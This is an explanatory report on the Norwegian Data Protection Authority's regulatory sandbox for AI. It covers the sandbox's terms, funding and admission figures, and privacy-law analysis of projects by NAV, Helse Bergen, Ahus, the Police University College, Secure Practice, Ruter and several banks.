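# The Norwegian Data Protection Authority's regulatory sandbox for responsible AI

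## What the sandbox is and how a project passes through it

Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, enforces the rules on how companies and public bodies may use information about people. Since 2020 it has also run a regulatory sandbox, in which it helps a few organisations at a time work out how those rules apply to a specific project, usually one that uses artificial intelligence. The help is free. Over some months, Datatilsynet staff meet the project team to go through the legal difficulties, and the conclusions then appear in a public exit report. Paul and Åm (2025), in *From watchdogs to partners in tech innovation*, a case study based on the sandbox's documents and interviews with three officials, counted 16 projects by the end of 2024.

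The term "regulatory sandbox" comes from financial supervision. Regulators in several countries have let firms test new products on a limited number of customers for a limited time under close watch, and some have relaxed certain rules during the trial. Datatilsynet adopted the name and the close contact with participants, but it does not relax any rules.

### What a participant gets, and what the law still requires

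Datatilsynet set out the sandbox's terms in a framework document for applicants. *Evaluering av Datatilsynets sandkasse for kunstig intelligens* (Stenstadvold, Eriksen and Markussen, 2023), an evaluation that Datatilsynet commissioned from the consultancy Agenda Kaupang, goes through the document point by point. Datatilsynet cannot exempt anyone from the law. It does not approve products, so participants leave with advice and a public report but no certificate. It also does not offer a test platform or other technical infrastructure, so participants build and test their systems on their own equipment. They remain responsible for the legality of what they do.

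The framework is slightly more accommodating on enforcement. Datatilsynet does not intend to use corrective measures, such as orders, reprimands and fines, against an organisation while it takes part. The largest fines can reach 20 million euros or 4 per cent of a company's global turnover. Datatilsynet's stated intention falls short of immunity and covers only the period in the sandbox, so a company that launches an unlawful product after leaving gets no protection from having taken part.

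Officials in the ministries that fund the sandbox told the evaluators that its terms are so strict because participation should not give a company an advantage over its competitors. For the same reason, Datatilsynet publishes the results and does not grant approvals. Participants still gain some advantage, since few other companies get months of advice from their regulator.

The advice mostly concerns the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also applies in Norway, and a few of the GDPR's concepts recur in nearly every project. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, and it is responsible for the lawfulness of the processing. It needs a legal basis, which is one of the grounds in Article 6 of the GDPR, such as consent, a contract or a task in the public interest. To process health data or other sensitive information, it also needs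 an exception under Article 9. A public body that relies on a public task must also identify a supplementary legal basis, which is a provision of national law that supports the processing.

A controller needs a legal basis for both developing and using an AI system. In the development phase, developers build and train a model on past data, often about thousands of people who have no open case. In the use phase, someone applies the finished model to one person's case. A statute that allows use does not necessarily allow development, as the project of NAV, the Norwegian labour and welfare administration, showed. Many of the systems in the sandbox also carry out profiling, the automated processing of personal data to assess or predict something about a person. Most systems provide decision support, meaning that a person weighs the output together with other information before deciding. This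 matters because the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have serious effects on people.

Datatilsynet can also advise on the other privacy laws it supervises, including the acts on police registers, health registers, health research and patient records. It depends on others for questions outside privacy law. One expert told the evaluators that a project had stopped because of another ministry's rules, over which Datatilsynet had no say.

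### Origin and funding

Datatilsynet modelled its sandbox on that of the Information Commissioner's Office, the United Kingdom's data protection authority, and took much of its working method from there. The British sandbox was already running, for products that use personal data in new ways, and it too gave advice without exemptions. Paul and Åm's informants recalled a field trip to England, and said that Datatilsynet had been lobbying for its own sandbox for some years before the government took up the idea.

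Erna Solberg's government announced the sandbox in its national strategy for artificial intelligence in January 2020. It expected the sandbox to help companies understand the rules better and get from development to market faster. The authorities would learn about the technology early enough to write useful guidance and to see which industries needed their own codes of practice. Datatilsynet set up the sandbox that autumn, initially for two years. Early presentation slides on the website of Digdir, the Norwegian Digitalisation Agency, list more than 60 organisations that Datatilsynet talked to about it. Two of them, the municipalities' association KS and Oslo's education agency, took part in the first round.

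The Ministry of Local Government and Modernisation provided all of the sandbox's funding in 2020, NOK 3.0 million. Five more ministries contributed NOK 1 million each in 2021, when funding totalled NOK 9.0 million, and the total was NOK 9.2 million in 2022. Most of the money went on salaries. According to Datatilsynet's *Årsrapport for 2021*, its annual report for the sandbox's first year of operation, the sandbox had about five full-time equivalents, in an authority with just over 60. The ministries attached few conditions because they knew little about sandboxes and did not want to steer a legally independent authority.

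Since 2023 the sandbox has had permanent funding and a wider remit, "privacy-friendly innovation and digitalisation", so projects no longer have to involve AI. The ministry's reason, given in that year's letter of allocation, was that many organisations stop short of what the GDPR allows because they fear breaking complicated rules that carry severe penalties. On this view, the sandbox exists partly to correct excessive caution.

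### From application to exit report

The framework for the first four rounds set four criteria for admission. A project had to use AI or otherwise concern it, whether the applicant was developing a system or adopting a finished one, and it had to benefit individuals or society. The applicant had to be able to benefit substantially from taking part and had to fall under Datatilsynet's authority. Beyond these minimum requirements, Datatilsynet looked for a mix of private and public, large and small applicants, and above all for questions whose answers others could use.

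Applicants first submitted a short application to establish whether the project suited the sandbox, then could refine it in discussion with Datatilsynet during a fuller second stage. An interdisciplinary internal committee interviewed every applicant, including 25 in the first round. An external reference group then gave its view on the benefit to society. Its members came from Innovation Norway, the state's agency for business development; the Norwegian Computing Center, a research institute; the Equality and Anti-Discrimination Ombud; and Tekna, a union for graduates in science and technology. Datatilsynet's management made the final choice.

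One example is Finterai, a start-up that entered the sandbox in November 2021. Banks must check their customers' transactions for money laundering, but each bank sees too few criminal transactions to learn what distinguishes them. Its software therefore flags far too many innocent ones, which staff have to check by hand. Pooling the data would help, but transactions contain personal data that banks may not freely share. Finterai proposed federated learning, in which each bank trains a common model on its own data and shares only what the model has learned.

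After admission, the participant and Datatilsynet write a project plan together, which Datatilsynet publishes. The plan states what guidance the participant needs and how the two sides will work on it. Finterai's project covered who counts as the controller, how to keep the amount of data to a minimum, and security. Narrowing the questions turned out to be important. Datatilsynet wrote of the first round, in its annual report for 2021, that a project which takes on too much has trouble going into depth, where the useful answers are usually found.

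Three to five workshops follow, usually over three to six months. A project manager from Datatilsynet spends about half of their working time on the project. Two or three colleagues, who may be lawyers, technologists or social scientists depending on the project's needs, spend less. The group may work through a data protection impact assessment, the risk analysis that the GDPR requires before high-risk processing, or compare technical and legal solutions to a problem. Some first-round projects held focus groups with the people whose data the system would use. When a question falls within another regulator's field, that regulator can join. The Financial Supervisory Authority, Finanstilsynet, took part in the portions of Finterai's project that concerned financial law (Finanstilsynet, 2022). Datatilsynet had already helped with a project in Finanstilsynet's own sandbox in 2020.

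Datatilsynet is mainly responsible for the exit report, and writing begins during the workshops. The draft then goes through internal approval, which involves the reference group. Both participants and Datatilsynet found this stage too slow. The finished report gives guidance but does not bind Datatilsynet or the participant, and another organisation with different data or a different purpose has to make its own assessment.

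Datatilsynet justifies spending months on a single hospital or start-up by publishing the answer for others with the same problem. Staff told the evaluators that without this spread of knowledge, the sandbox would in practice be free consultancy for a chosen few. For the same reason, Datatilsynet prefers open legal questions, and the framework describes real uncertainty about how to interpret the rules as especially interesting. Where the law is clear, ordinary guidance is enough. Many early applicants, however, wanted to know whether they had a legal basis for using their data. Datatilsynet met that demand by developing an online course on the subject with Digital Norway, an organisation that helps businesses to digitalise.

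### Who applied and who got in

Datatilsynet supplied the evaluators with figures for the first four rounds. The admission rates in the last column follow from them.

| Round | Deadline | Applications | Private / public applicants | Admitted | Admission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 January 2021 | 25 | 14 / 11 | 4 | 16% |
| 2 | 15 September 2021 | 21 | 15 / 6 | 4 | 19% |
| 3 | 25 March 2022 | 11 | 8 / 3 | 3 | 27% |
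| 4 | 1 February 2023 | 6 | 4 / 2 | 2 | 33% |
| Total | | 63 | 41 / 22 | 13 | 21% |

An applicant's chances thus doubled in two years, because applications fell faster than places. In its annual report for 2022, Datatilsynet attributed the fall in the third round to advertising less widely and being more precise about the kind of project it wanted. It also blamed weaker marketing for the low number of applications in 2023, when it received six. Stenstadvold and colleagues accept these explanations and add that having few but well-defined applications need not be a problem, although it makes a broad mix of participants harder to achieve. The first rounds support the point about precision, since many of the 46 applications in 2021 were for something the sandbox was not meant to provide. Still, nobody seems to have asked the organisations that stayed away, so it is unclear whether some of them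 had looked at the terms and decided that months of work without an approval at the end were not worth it.

For the second round, the evaluation counts four admissions but describes only three projects: Finterai, the hospital trust Helse Bergen, and the software company Simplifai together with NVE, the Norwegian Water Resources and Energy Directorate. Datatilsynet's annual report for 2021 also gives three projects for the round. This fits the evaluation's total of ten completed projects by April 2023 (four, three and three), and Paul and Åm's total of 16 by the end of 2024 is correct only if the round had three. Simplifai and NVE were most likely counted separately, since the evaluation introduces its list as four "participants/projects". Alternatively, a fourth applicant may have withdrawn before the start, but neither annual report mentions one. With three admissions, the admission rate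 for the round drops to 14 per cent.

Large public bodies have come to dominate the sandbox, although nearly two thirds of the applications came from the private sector. Paul and Åm found that nine of the 16 projects dealt explicitly with public services or administration, and that four more touched on them. Some of these projects came from private companies that sell to the public sector, such as Simplifai with its tool for archiving e-mail. But public applicants were also more likely to take part in a project. In the first four rounds, 27 per cent of them did so (six of 22), compared with 15 per cent of private applicants (six of 41), if KS and the Oslo region's public transport company Ruter count as public.

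The criteria probably account for much of the difference. A hospital or welfare agency can show a benefit to society more easily than a start-up, and its legal problem tends to recur in every other hospital or agency. The question of a supplementary legal basis, one of the least settled in the field, arises mainly for public bodies. A large institution is also more likely to have a project mature enough to raise concrete questions, as NAV and Helse Bergen did. The numbers are small, though, and one different choice in each round would have changed the pattern.

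### Generative AI, bank data and the end of fixed rounds

Datatilsynet announced four projects for a fifth round on 21 December 2023. Their common theme was generative AI, which produces text or images. Paul and Åm call it a priority, but according to a notice in DataGuidance's *Norway*, Datatilsynet said the theme had emerged without specific planning. The best-known project of that period is the test of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology.

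The next intake was very different. In November 2024, Datatilsynet and Finanstilsynet jointly invited banks to propose projects on sharing data to fight economic crime, with a deadline in January 2025. Finanstilsynet's *Invitasjon til regulatorisk sandkasse* (2024) explains that society expects banks to detect fraud and money laundering, which often requires information that another bank holds. But privacy law sets general conditions for passing on personal data, the rules on professional secrecy limit what financial firms may tell each other and the police, and the money laundering act contains its own restrictions. The invitation no longer focused on AI, which the sandbox's wider remit from 2023 allowed.

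Five applications arrived and the authorities admitted all five, as Finanstilsynet's *Fem prosjekter tas inn i den regulatoriske sandkassen for å utforske datadeling* (2025) reported in February 2025. Datatilsynet's director, Line Coll, stressed that the sandbox would not build technical solutions, which the banks do best themselves, and would keep to the regulatory questions. The participants brought these:

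- The banks DNB, Nordea, SpareBank 1 and Eika, with the Norwegian Computing Center, asked how far payment providers may share data to prevent, investigate or expose payment fraud, and whether the law needs to change.
- Stø, the company behind the electronic identity BankID, asked whether it could collect and share more data from the websites and services where people use BankID.
- Finans Norge Forsikringsdrift, which is part of the insurance industry's own organisation, proposed a channel through which the public could report suspected insurance fraud.
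- Eika Gruppen, an alliance of almost 50 local savings banks, and the consultancy KPMG asked how far the alliance could centralise its members' work against money laundering.
- BN Bank and Skatteforsk, a centre for tax research, wanted to make better use of the information on economic crime that banks already collect and report.

Datatilsynet's *Reports from the sandbox projects*, its English list of exit reports, dates the reports on the first four projects 18 February 2026 and includes none from BN Bank and Skatteforsk. That may be why Datatilsynet's *Årsrapport for 2025* refers to four finance projects in some places and five in others. The savings banks' project produced the clearest answer. Datatilsynet's *Information sharing to strengthen anti-money laundering efforts* reports the project's conclusion that current rules give banks limited scope to share data. A good part of the alliance's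 plan to pool its work would therefore need new legislation.

Participants wrote at least three of the four reports. In earlier projects, Datatilsynet wrote the exit report, so a reader could take it as the regulator's own view of the law. A report by a bank or its consultants, even one written under the guidance of two authorities, is weaker evidence of what Datatilsynet would accept in an inspection.

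The round brought the two authorities closer to rulemaking. In 2025 they met several times to discuss consultation papers that Finanstilsynet was preparing, which set out proposed legal changes for public comment. One paper dealt with the financial industry's access to the national population register, and the other with how financial firms may share information to combat economic crime, which was also the subject of the sandbox projects. Datatilsynet also met the working group considering how Norway should implement new EU anti-money-laundering legislation. Coll wrote in the annual report that the projects had produced concrete results for legislation, but the report does not identify the provisions they changed.

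There has been no numbered round since. In 2025 Datatilsynet reorganised the sandbox to take in projects continuously, write shorter reports and reuse the answers in the general guidance on its website. One full-time coordinator now runs it and borrows staff from the rest of the authority for each project. Eight projects were under way at the end of 2025, counting all five from finance. Datatilsynet was also working with the Norwegian Directorate of Health on AI that answers health questions, and helping to plan the separate sandbox that the EU's AI Act requires, which will belong to the new unit KI Norge. *Historisk KI-gjennomgang* (Blom, 2026), published in the local government newspaper *Kommunal Rapport* in October 2026, describes a report that may be a more recent result of the continuous intake. In the report, Datatilsynet concludes that three municipalities, Kongsvinger, Stange and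 Ringsaker, can use AI in child welfare.

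## Predicting sickness and need in public services: NAV, Helse Bergen and similar cases

The welfare agency NAV follows up people on sick leave at fixed points. The employer and the sick employee hold a first meeting within seven weeks. At eight weeks, NAV checks whether the employee is in work-related activity or qualifies for an exemption. Before the absence passes 26 weeks, NAV must consider a further "dialogue meeting" between the employee, the employer and whoever certified the absence, usually a doctor. NAV has to decide in week 17 whether to hold this meeting, so an adviser must judge whether the employee will be back at work nine weeks later.

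NAV suspected that it was calling too many unnecessary meetings, which burdened everyone who had to attend. It built a machine learning model to predict how long an absence would last. According to NAV, the sandbox project on the model ran from spring to autumn 2021. The tool was nearly ready by then, and NAV had done thorough legal work. Datatilsynet's exit report, *Sluttrapport fra sandkasseprosjektet med NAV* (2022), therefore describes the project as closer to quality control than to joint innovation.

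In an early design, the adviser sees the prediction with three factors that point to a longer absence and three that point to a shorter one. The screen also shows whether the employer and the sick person think a meeting is necessary. The adviser then decides whether to hold one.

### A legal basis for using the model, but perhaps not for building it

NAV relied on Article 6(1)(e) of the GDPR, which lets a public body process personal data when necessary to exercise official authority. For diagnoses and other health data, it relied on Article 9(2)(b), which covers duties and rights under social security law. Both provisions require a supplementary legal basis, which must guard against arbitrary decisions and be clear enough for people to foresee how the authorities will use their data. This legal basis should be clearer when the processing is more intrusive, but it does not have to mention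 machine learning.

NAV relied mainly on section 8-7a of the National Insurance Act, which requires the meeting unless it is "clearly unnecessary". NAV read this together with section 21-4, which gives it a general power to collect the information it needs for its tasks, and with its duty under the Public Administration Act to inform itself as well as possible before making a decision. It also cited section 4a of the NAV Act, which covers its processing of personal data.

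These provisions fit the use phase fairly well, because the adviser uses a sick person's data to make a decision that the statute requires about that same person. NAV argued that the law does not prescribe a method, so a prediction model needed no special authority as long as the processing was necessary and proportionate. The decisive question was whether the model would be more intrusive for the person than the existing procedure. NAV concluded that the processing was proportionate, and Datatilsynet agreed that NAV could have a legal basis for it.

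For the development phase, however, Datatilsynet considered the legal basis doubtful, without declaring the training unlawful. To train the model, NAV needs records about many people who are no longer on sick leave, including their diagnoses, their absence histories and doctors' free-text comments on their sick notes. Datatilsynet found that sections 8-7a and 21-4, on a natural reading, allow NAV to process data to assess a specific case but not to build a tool for future cases. The amount and sensitivity of the data also required a clearer provision than NAV could point to.

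Training a model means going through the health data of thousands of people for a new purpose. An experienced adviser also learns from past cases, and nobody demands a statute for that, but the adviser had to handle those cases anyway. Datatilsynet acknowledged that society could benefit from better tools at NAV, but it wanted the legislature to make that choice after public consultation. Researchers have since criticised the authority for seeking legal changes on behalf of sandbox participants.

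According to the full reasoning in the NAV report, NAV can lawfully use the model only if it had a legal basis for developing it. The summary makes this easy to miss. It states that NAV has a legal basis for use but that the basis for development is uncertain, so a reader who stops there might think NAV could run the finished model as long as it did no further training.

Datatilsynet came to a similar result for Simplifai's e-mail archiving tool. It concluded that public bodies may use the tool as decision support, but that it is uncertain whether they may let the model keep learning from personal data that has not been anonymised. Archiving e-mail is far less intrusive than predicting illness, so the problem extends well beyond health data. Norwegian statutes typically authorise public bodies to handle cases, and few legislators considered that the records might later be used to train a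 model.

### When a prediction becomes a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This rule does not cover NAV's model as long as an adviser really makes the decision, but Datatilsynet saw several ways in which the adviser's role could become a formality. Advisers handle many cases a day. If the predictions usually seem right, it is tempting to follow them every time, so an accurate model could make advisers less attentive than a poor one. New employees may find it especially hard to overrule a system that draws on so much more data than they do.

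Datatilsynet recommended training, information that advisers can weigh against the rest of the case, and routines for detecting when decisions have become automatic in practice. NAV could, for example, record how often advisers depart from the prediction. If they almost never do, they may be following it without making their own judgement.

NAV also hoped to automate the whole process eventually, so the project examined how much a decision about a meeting affects the person. A summons creates a duty to attend, and someone who doesn't attend can in the worst case lose their sickness benefit. An automated summons may therefore reach the threshold in Article 22, even though it is not a formal administrative decision under Norwegian law. A decision not to call a meeting may fall below the threshold, because it imposes no duty and the sick person can still ask for a meeting. This holds only if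 people can use that right in practice, and Datatilsynet noted that not everyone on sick leave has the resources to do so.

NAV could most easily automate decisions not to hold a meeting under Article 22, and these are also the decisions that save time. But wrongly deciding against a meeting deprives someone of help in getting back to work, which NAV regarded as the more serious mistake. Datatilsynet left it to NAV to assess whether it could separate the two kinds of decision in practice.

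### Comparing mistakes across groups

The model is supposed to treat people differently, since some need a meeting and others do not. It is fair if it distinguishes between them correctly and without discriminating. NAV chose to judge this by outcomes, comparing groups with each other rather than with an outside standard. Because section 8-7a makes the meeting the rule, NAV counted failing to hold a needed meeting as worse than holding an unnecessary one, and it should hold the meeting when in doubt.

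Suppose, as an invented example, that the model assesses two groups of 1,000 people, and 200 people in each group need a meeting. The model misses 20 of them in the first group and 50 in the second, so 10 per cent of those who need a meeting go without one in the first group and 25 per cent in the second. It also proposes needless meetings for 80 people in the first group and 50 in the second. That makes 100 mistakes in each group, so the model is right 90 per cent of the time in both. Comparing overall accuracy would reveal no difference, but NAV's approach would show that the second group is worse off.

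The model predicts the length of an absence, which only approximates the need for a meeting, but the example assumes that NAV knows who needed one. Datatilsynet mentioned pregnant women, who may have long absences even though a meeting is clearly unnecessary. The same may be true of people with a partial disability pension who are on sick leave from their remaining work and expect to move to a full pension. Group comparisons can also miss a person whose rare combination of characteristics leads to a very bad result. Such a result may be unfair under the GDPR even if no group as a whole is at a disadvantage.

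NAV also had to decide which groups to compare. It used sex, age, diagnosis and other characteristics with firm support in the Equality and Anti-Discrimination Act. Datatilsynet invited the Equality and Anti-Discrimination Ombud to discuss the choice, and they considered combinations of characteristics, as well as people with substance dependence, caring responsibilities or low incomes.

Here, checking for bias conflicts with privacy. NAV cannot calculate the two miss rates in the example without knowing which group each person belongs to. It has this information for diagnosis, because the model already uses it. To find out whether the model performs worse for people with substance dependence, NAV might have to add sensitive information that is irrelevant to the meeting. That would require a new assessment of lawfulness, and people on sick leave could reasonably expect NAV not to use such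 information. If NAV leaves it out, the model may still disadvantage the group through other variables without NAV finding out. Anonymised or synthetic data might help, but the project did not explore them in depth, and Datatilsynet doubted that a complete answer exists.

Even a good measurement of unequal treatment would not settle whether it is unlawful discrimination. Holding a needless meeting, or failing to hold a needed one, may be too minor to count, whereas a model that decided on benefits would probably be judged more strictly. Advisers may also treat groups unequally today, but nobody can see it in thousands of separate judgements. A model would make the inequality measurable, and Datatilsynet thought it hardly possible to set a percentage that discrimination law would tolerate.

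### What to tell advisers and people on sick leave

The GDPR requires organisations to give people additional information about the logic of fully automated decisions. NAV's decision support did not clearly fall under that duty, but Datatilsynet saw good reasons to explain the model because it profiles people and NAV has much more power than the person on sick leave. Even for fully automated decisions under Article 22, the right to an explanation of an individual result appears only in the GDPR's preamble, which is not binding on its own.

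NAV planned to tell people in advance that they could object to the prediction, and to describe how the model works and which data it uses. It was also considering whether to show each person the main factors behind their own result. Advisers would get a general description of the model and an explanation of each prediction. They could not make practical use of a list of how 100 variables had contributed, so NAV had to group the variables and select a few, which makes the explanation less exact but easier to use. Advisers who distrust the model may ignore it, and those who see nearly the same explanation in every case will learn little from it over time. Datatilsynet suggested showing how the model performs for comparable groups, so that advisers could spot unfair treatment.

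### What has changed since 2022

NAV does not seem to have put the model into use. *Pålitelig og tillitsverdig digital velferdsforvaltning* (Köhler-Olsen, Fossestøl and colleagues, 2026), a study of NAV's digitalisation that NAV's directorate funded, found that the directorate did not use AI to apply the law or process cases. The directorate did use AI for other work, such as archiving, searching for information, programming and some decision support.

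There is no clear sign that NAV has received the explicit legal provision that Datatilsynet recommended. The gap was visible even before the sandbox project. A bill described in a committee report from the 2020–21 session of the Storting, Norway's parliament, proposed to let several pension funds reuse personal data to test and develop IT systems. It left NAV out because the amount and nature of NAV's data called for a broader approach, which the government would take up separately. *Innstilling fra kommunal- og forvaltningskomiteen om Endringar i bustøttelova* describes a bill from the 2025–26 session to give Husbanken, the state housing bank, a clear legal basis for automated decisions on housing support, but that bill does not necessarily cover training models.

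According to Köhler-Olsen and colleagues, section 4a of the NAV Act already allows NAV to make fully automated decisions with significant effects, including those based on profiling. But when the ministry proposed the provision, it did not intend AI to decide benefit claims with complicated conditions. That would require more specific rules and a fuller assessment of the consequences. A dialogue meeting is not a benefit, but deciding whether one is "clearly unnecessary" also requires judgement, so NAV could hardly rely on section 4a with confidence.

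The researchers also support a broad reading of Article 22, under which procedural decisions that use profiling can count as significant. This would weaken the argument that NAV may automate decisions not to hold a meeting. The EU's AI Act, which was not yet part of the European Economic Area agreement when they wrote, could add duties. It classifies as high-risk AI that assesses people's right to essential public benefits and services, with no exemption if the system profiles people. If a dialogue meeting counts as such a service, NAV would have to assess the model's effect on fundamental rights and assign competent staff to oversee the model.

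NAV has had mixed views of the sandbox. It wrote in its response to the proposed Norwegian AI law, *Høringssvar fra Arbeids- og velferdsdirektoratet til ny lov om kunstig intelligens* (2025), that Datatilsynet's projects could be hard to get into, required a lot of resources and were not always flexible. It also warned that early answers from an AI Act sandbox might become fixed before anyone properly understood the new rules.

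### Two hospitals: readmissions and heart failure

The hospital trust Helse Bergen wanted to predict which patients would soon return to hospital. *Ressursplanlegging i sjukehuset med kunstig intelligens* (Hodneland, 2022), a presentation from the trust during the sandbox project, reported that about 10 per cent of its patients accounted for some 53 per cent of patient days in its non-psychiatric wards. Many of these patients returned repeatedly. The trust used the national definition of a readmission, which is an emergency admission between eight hours and 30 days after discharge, whatever the cause.

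The preliminary model used only the patient's admission history. Hodneland listed many other possible predictors, including age, laboratory results, drug use, genetics and socio-economic status. The model would give a green, yellow or red alert, and staff could separately score how frail the patient was. A doctor would consider both and decide whether to offer extra follow-up from a team that works across services. Early results suggested that the model could identify high-risk patients with some certainty. Hodneland was cautious about the field as a whole, where he found more visions than solid evidence that AI improves how hospitals are run.

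The presentation based its legal discussion on the rules for health registers that hospitals keep to treat patients, and on patients' rights to information, consent and participation in their care. In Hodneland's view, AI-based decision support does not really differ from other clinical decision support, provided that a clinician makes the decision and the hospital can explain the result to both doctor and patient, controls the risk of discrimination and poor quality, and monitors the model continuously. This was the trust's position before the 2023 exit report, in which Datatilsynet and Helse Bergen set out what the tool should look like to comply with data protection law. It is unclear whether doctors later used the tool regularly.

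Mistakes have milder consequences in Bergen than at NAV. A false alarm takes up some of the team's time, and a patient the model misses gets the same standard follow-up as without the model. Neither mistake imposes a duty on the patient. Hospitals may also have had better legal support for development. A government bill to amend the acts on health personnel and patient records dealt specifically with developing decision-support tools as well as using them.

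Akershus University Hospital (Ahus) brought a model that predicts heart failure from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The project, in which the Ombud took part, focused on bias. In *Fairness in Artificial Intelligence*, a short paper by participants from Ahus and Datatilsynet, Ranjbar, Skolt and colleagues (2023) traced bias to four sources: existing inequalities in health care, data collection, the design and deployment of the model, and unfair or incorrect use. They judged the risk to be low for this model but still recommended checks on the data, training for clinicians, and monitoring that would allow Ahus to retrain the model if necessary. Retraining returns the hospital to the development phase, so retraining to reduce bias may itself need a legal basis.

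Ahus had the same problem as NAV, since it generally had no data on the characteristics that discrimination law protects. But the paper suggested a wider test than NAV's comparison of model outcomes. A biased algorithm might be acceptable if patients received the same treatment in the end, because the law can consider the whole course of treatment. This test is reasonable if doctors catch the model's mistakes, but it protects patients little if doctors rely on the model too much. Datatilsynet had pointed out in the NAV project that human involvement does not guarantee a fairer result.

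Ahus later adopted the principle more generally. Its goals for AI (Ahus, 2024) require protection against discrimination throughout a system's life and an assessment of fundamental rights whenever the hospital introduces or changes a system. In May 2026, Stenhede, Orstad and colleagues were still investigating which features of the heart are associated with AI predictions of heart failure from ECGs, though not necessarily with the model from the sandbox (*Associations Between Echocardiographic Traits and AI–ECG Predictions of Heart Failure*).

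### Pupils' data and grooming conversations

The AVT project, whose Norwegian initials stand for activity data for assessment and adaptation, raised the question of legal basis in schools. KS, Oslo's education agency and a research centre at the University of Bergen wanted to use learning analytics, which analyses the data pupils generate in digital learning tools, to help schools assess each pupil and adapt the teaching. Datatilsynet said the central question was how to do this while protecting pupils' privacy. By the reasoning in the NAV case, a school's responsibility for assessing a pupil is a good argument for using that pupil's data, but a weaker one for training a model on data from thousands of others. Children also have little choice about taking part, which strengthens the case for a clear statute.

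PrevBOT, a research project led by the Norwegian Police University College, had the opposite problem to NAV's. The college wanted to train a tool to recognise grooming, in which an adult builds contact with a child to abuse them. It would use chat logs from criminal cases in which the courts had found grooming. The finished tool would monitor the open internet, identify places that needed extra attention and flag ongoing conversations so that the police could step in.

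Datatilsynet's summary of the project, *The Norwegian Police University College*, describes how the college could lawfully carry out the research. Datatilsynet considered it ethical to begin with data from criminal cases, but did not decide whether the police could lawfully use PrevBOT. In operation, the tool would analyse conversations between people not suspected of anything, as well as those of victims and offenders. Datatilsynet warned that permission to do the research might be of little value if the use turned out to be unlawful, and suggested that the college plan early for an assessment of that question, perhaps in a new sandbox project.

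The college hoped to make the tool easier to understand by building it on a Tsetlin machine, a fairly new machine-learning method that is good at classifying text and whose results should be easier to explain than a neural network's. Datatilsynet was hopeful but could assess the method only in theory. It was more concerned that a tool for preventing abuse might gradually become one for collecting evidence against suspects. It advised the college to identify unwanted uses early and try to prevent them during development.

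## Profiling employees and customers, and being open about it: Secure Practice, Ruter and NTNU

The start-up Secure Practice wanted to profile employees by the cyber security risk they pose to their employer, and to give each one training to match. NAV's model was meant to support one decision about a meeting, but an employer could use a security profile for much more, such as deciding whom to promote or trust with sensitive work. Datatilsynet published the exit report in March 2022, a week after the one on NAV.

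### What an employer may learn from a risk profile

Early slides on the project, available from Digdir, list a data protection impact assessment as necessary because machine learning was a new technology. Under legal basis, they list the Working Environment Act, Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR and a Norwegian regulation on employers' access to e-mail. Article 6(1)(f) allows processing that is necessary for a legitimate interest, unless the interests of the people concerned outweigh it.

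Employers can seldom rely on consent instead, because employees depend on them and may not feel free to refuse. Datatilsynet's *Copilot med personvernbriller på* (2024), the exit report from the NTNU project, makes this point and explains that processing is "necessary" if the organisation cannot reasonably achieve its purpose as effectively in a less intrusive way. For Secure Practice's customers, the obvious alternative is to give everyone the same course. Tailored training would have to work noticeably better to justify profiling each employee.

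The e-mail regulation sets a firmer limit by prohibiting employers from monitoring how employees use electronic equipment, unless the purpose is to administer the company's network or to detect or investigate security breaches in it. According to Datatilsynet's guidance, the ban applies when a measure amounts to monitoring, concerns employees' use of the equipment, and gives the employer access to the information. It can apply even if the employer never intended to monitor anyone.

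A security profile based on how people handle their e-mail could easily meet these conditions if managers can look up individual results. The exception for security breaches may not apply, since it concerns breaches in the network and not employees who might cause one. If only the employee can see the profile, the ban does not apply. Department-level figures would help the employer plan training, although in a department of three people they might reveal almost as much as individual results.

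The supplier and its customer also have to divide responsibility between them. An employer that buys the service decides why its employees are profiled, which suggests that the employer is the controller for that use. Secure Practice designs the profiling, so it may share the responsibility. If it also uses the employees' data to improve the product for other customers, it does so for its own purpose and needs its own legal basis.

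Employees would need to know which information goes into the profile, what each category leads to and, above all, whether their manager can see it. Someone who suspects their manager can has good reason to give flattering answers, which would make the training suit them less well.

### Ruter and the data on a passenger's phone

The public transport company Ruter planned to use AI in its app to give passengers personal travel suggestions. It took part in the sandbox in 2022. Ruter's *Kunstig intelligens AI inn i bærekraftarbeidet* (2023), part of its annual report, describes discussions with Datatilsynet on how to be open about the use of personal data, including why Ruter collects it.

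An app can keep much of this information from the company. According to Ruter's privacy policy, its app briefly processes a passenger's position on the phone itself to work out which larger areas they travel in. Ruter learns the municipality or statistical district and how often the passenger opens the app there, but not the exact location.

Ruter still bears responsibility for what happens on the phone, because a controller does not have to hold the data itself. Ruter decides what its app does with a passenger's location, while the passenger can at most turn a function on or off. The privacy policy is consistent with this, since it includes the local processing among Ruter's uses of personal data. Keeping data on the phone is still worthwhile, because nobody can steal a travel history from Ruter if Ruter never received it.

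It is harder to decide how precisely Ruter must describe its purposes in advance. The GDPR's principle of purpose limitation requires an organisation to have specific, explicitly stated purposes by the time it collects personal data. But a company that trains a model on travel patterns may not know what the patterns will show. As a hypothetical example, a Ruter model that suggests departures might also turn out to predict which passengers will stop buying monthly tickets. Using that prediction to send them offers would be a new purpose. Article 6(4) of the GDPR allows this if the new purpose is compatible with the original one, but Datatilsynet noted in 2024 that there were no guidelines or court rulings on how to apply the provision.

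In the NTNU project, Datatilsynet rejected "helping the user to carry out their tasks" as too vague a purpose. For Ruter, "improving the customer's journey" would probably be too vague as well. "Suggesting departures based on where and when the passenger usually travels" is specific enough for a passenger to understand, and it leaves Ruter free to change the model behind the suggestions. Ruter should tell passengers the purpose when it starts collecting the data, and again before it uses the data for something else.

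It is unclear whether Ruter launched the suggestions. *A.I. in Ruter* (Imam, 2023) presented them in November 2023 as one of Ruter's 13 entries in a national overview of 135 public-sector AI projects. No other organisation had as many entries.

### Openness when no decision is automated

In March 2023, four days after the Ruter report, Datatilsynet published *How to succeed with transparency*, an experience-based guide to communicating the use of AI. Its premise is that data protection law requires transparency whenever anyone uses AI with personal data. The guide also covers ethics and the design of the information.

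Article 5 and Articles 12 to 14 of the GDPR require an organisation to explain clearly and simply how it uses people's data, whether or not a human makes the final decision. The additional duty to explain the logic of fully automated decisions, which NAV considered when it planned its explanations to advisers, applies much more rarely, because the decisions must have legal or similarly significant effects on people. A suggested bus departure does not have such an effect, and the choice of a security course usually does not either. Both services would still have to explain how they use people's data.

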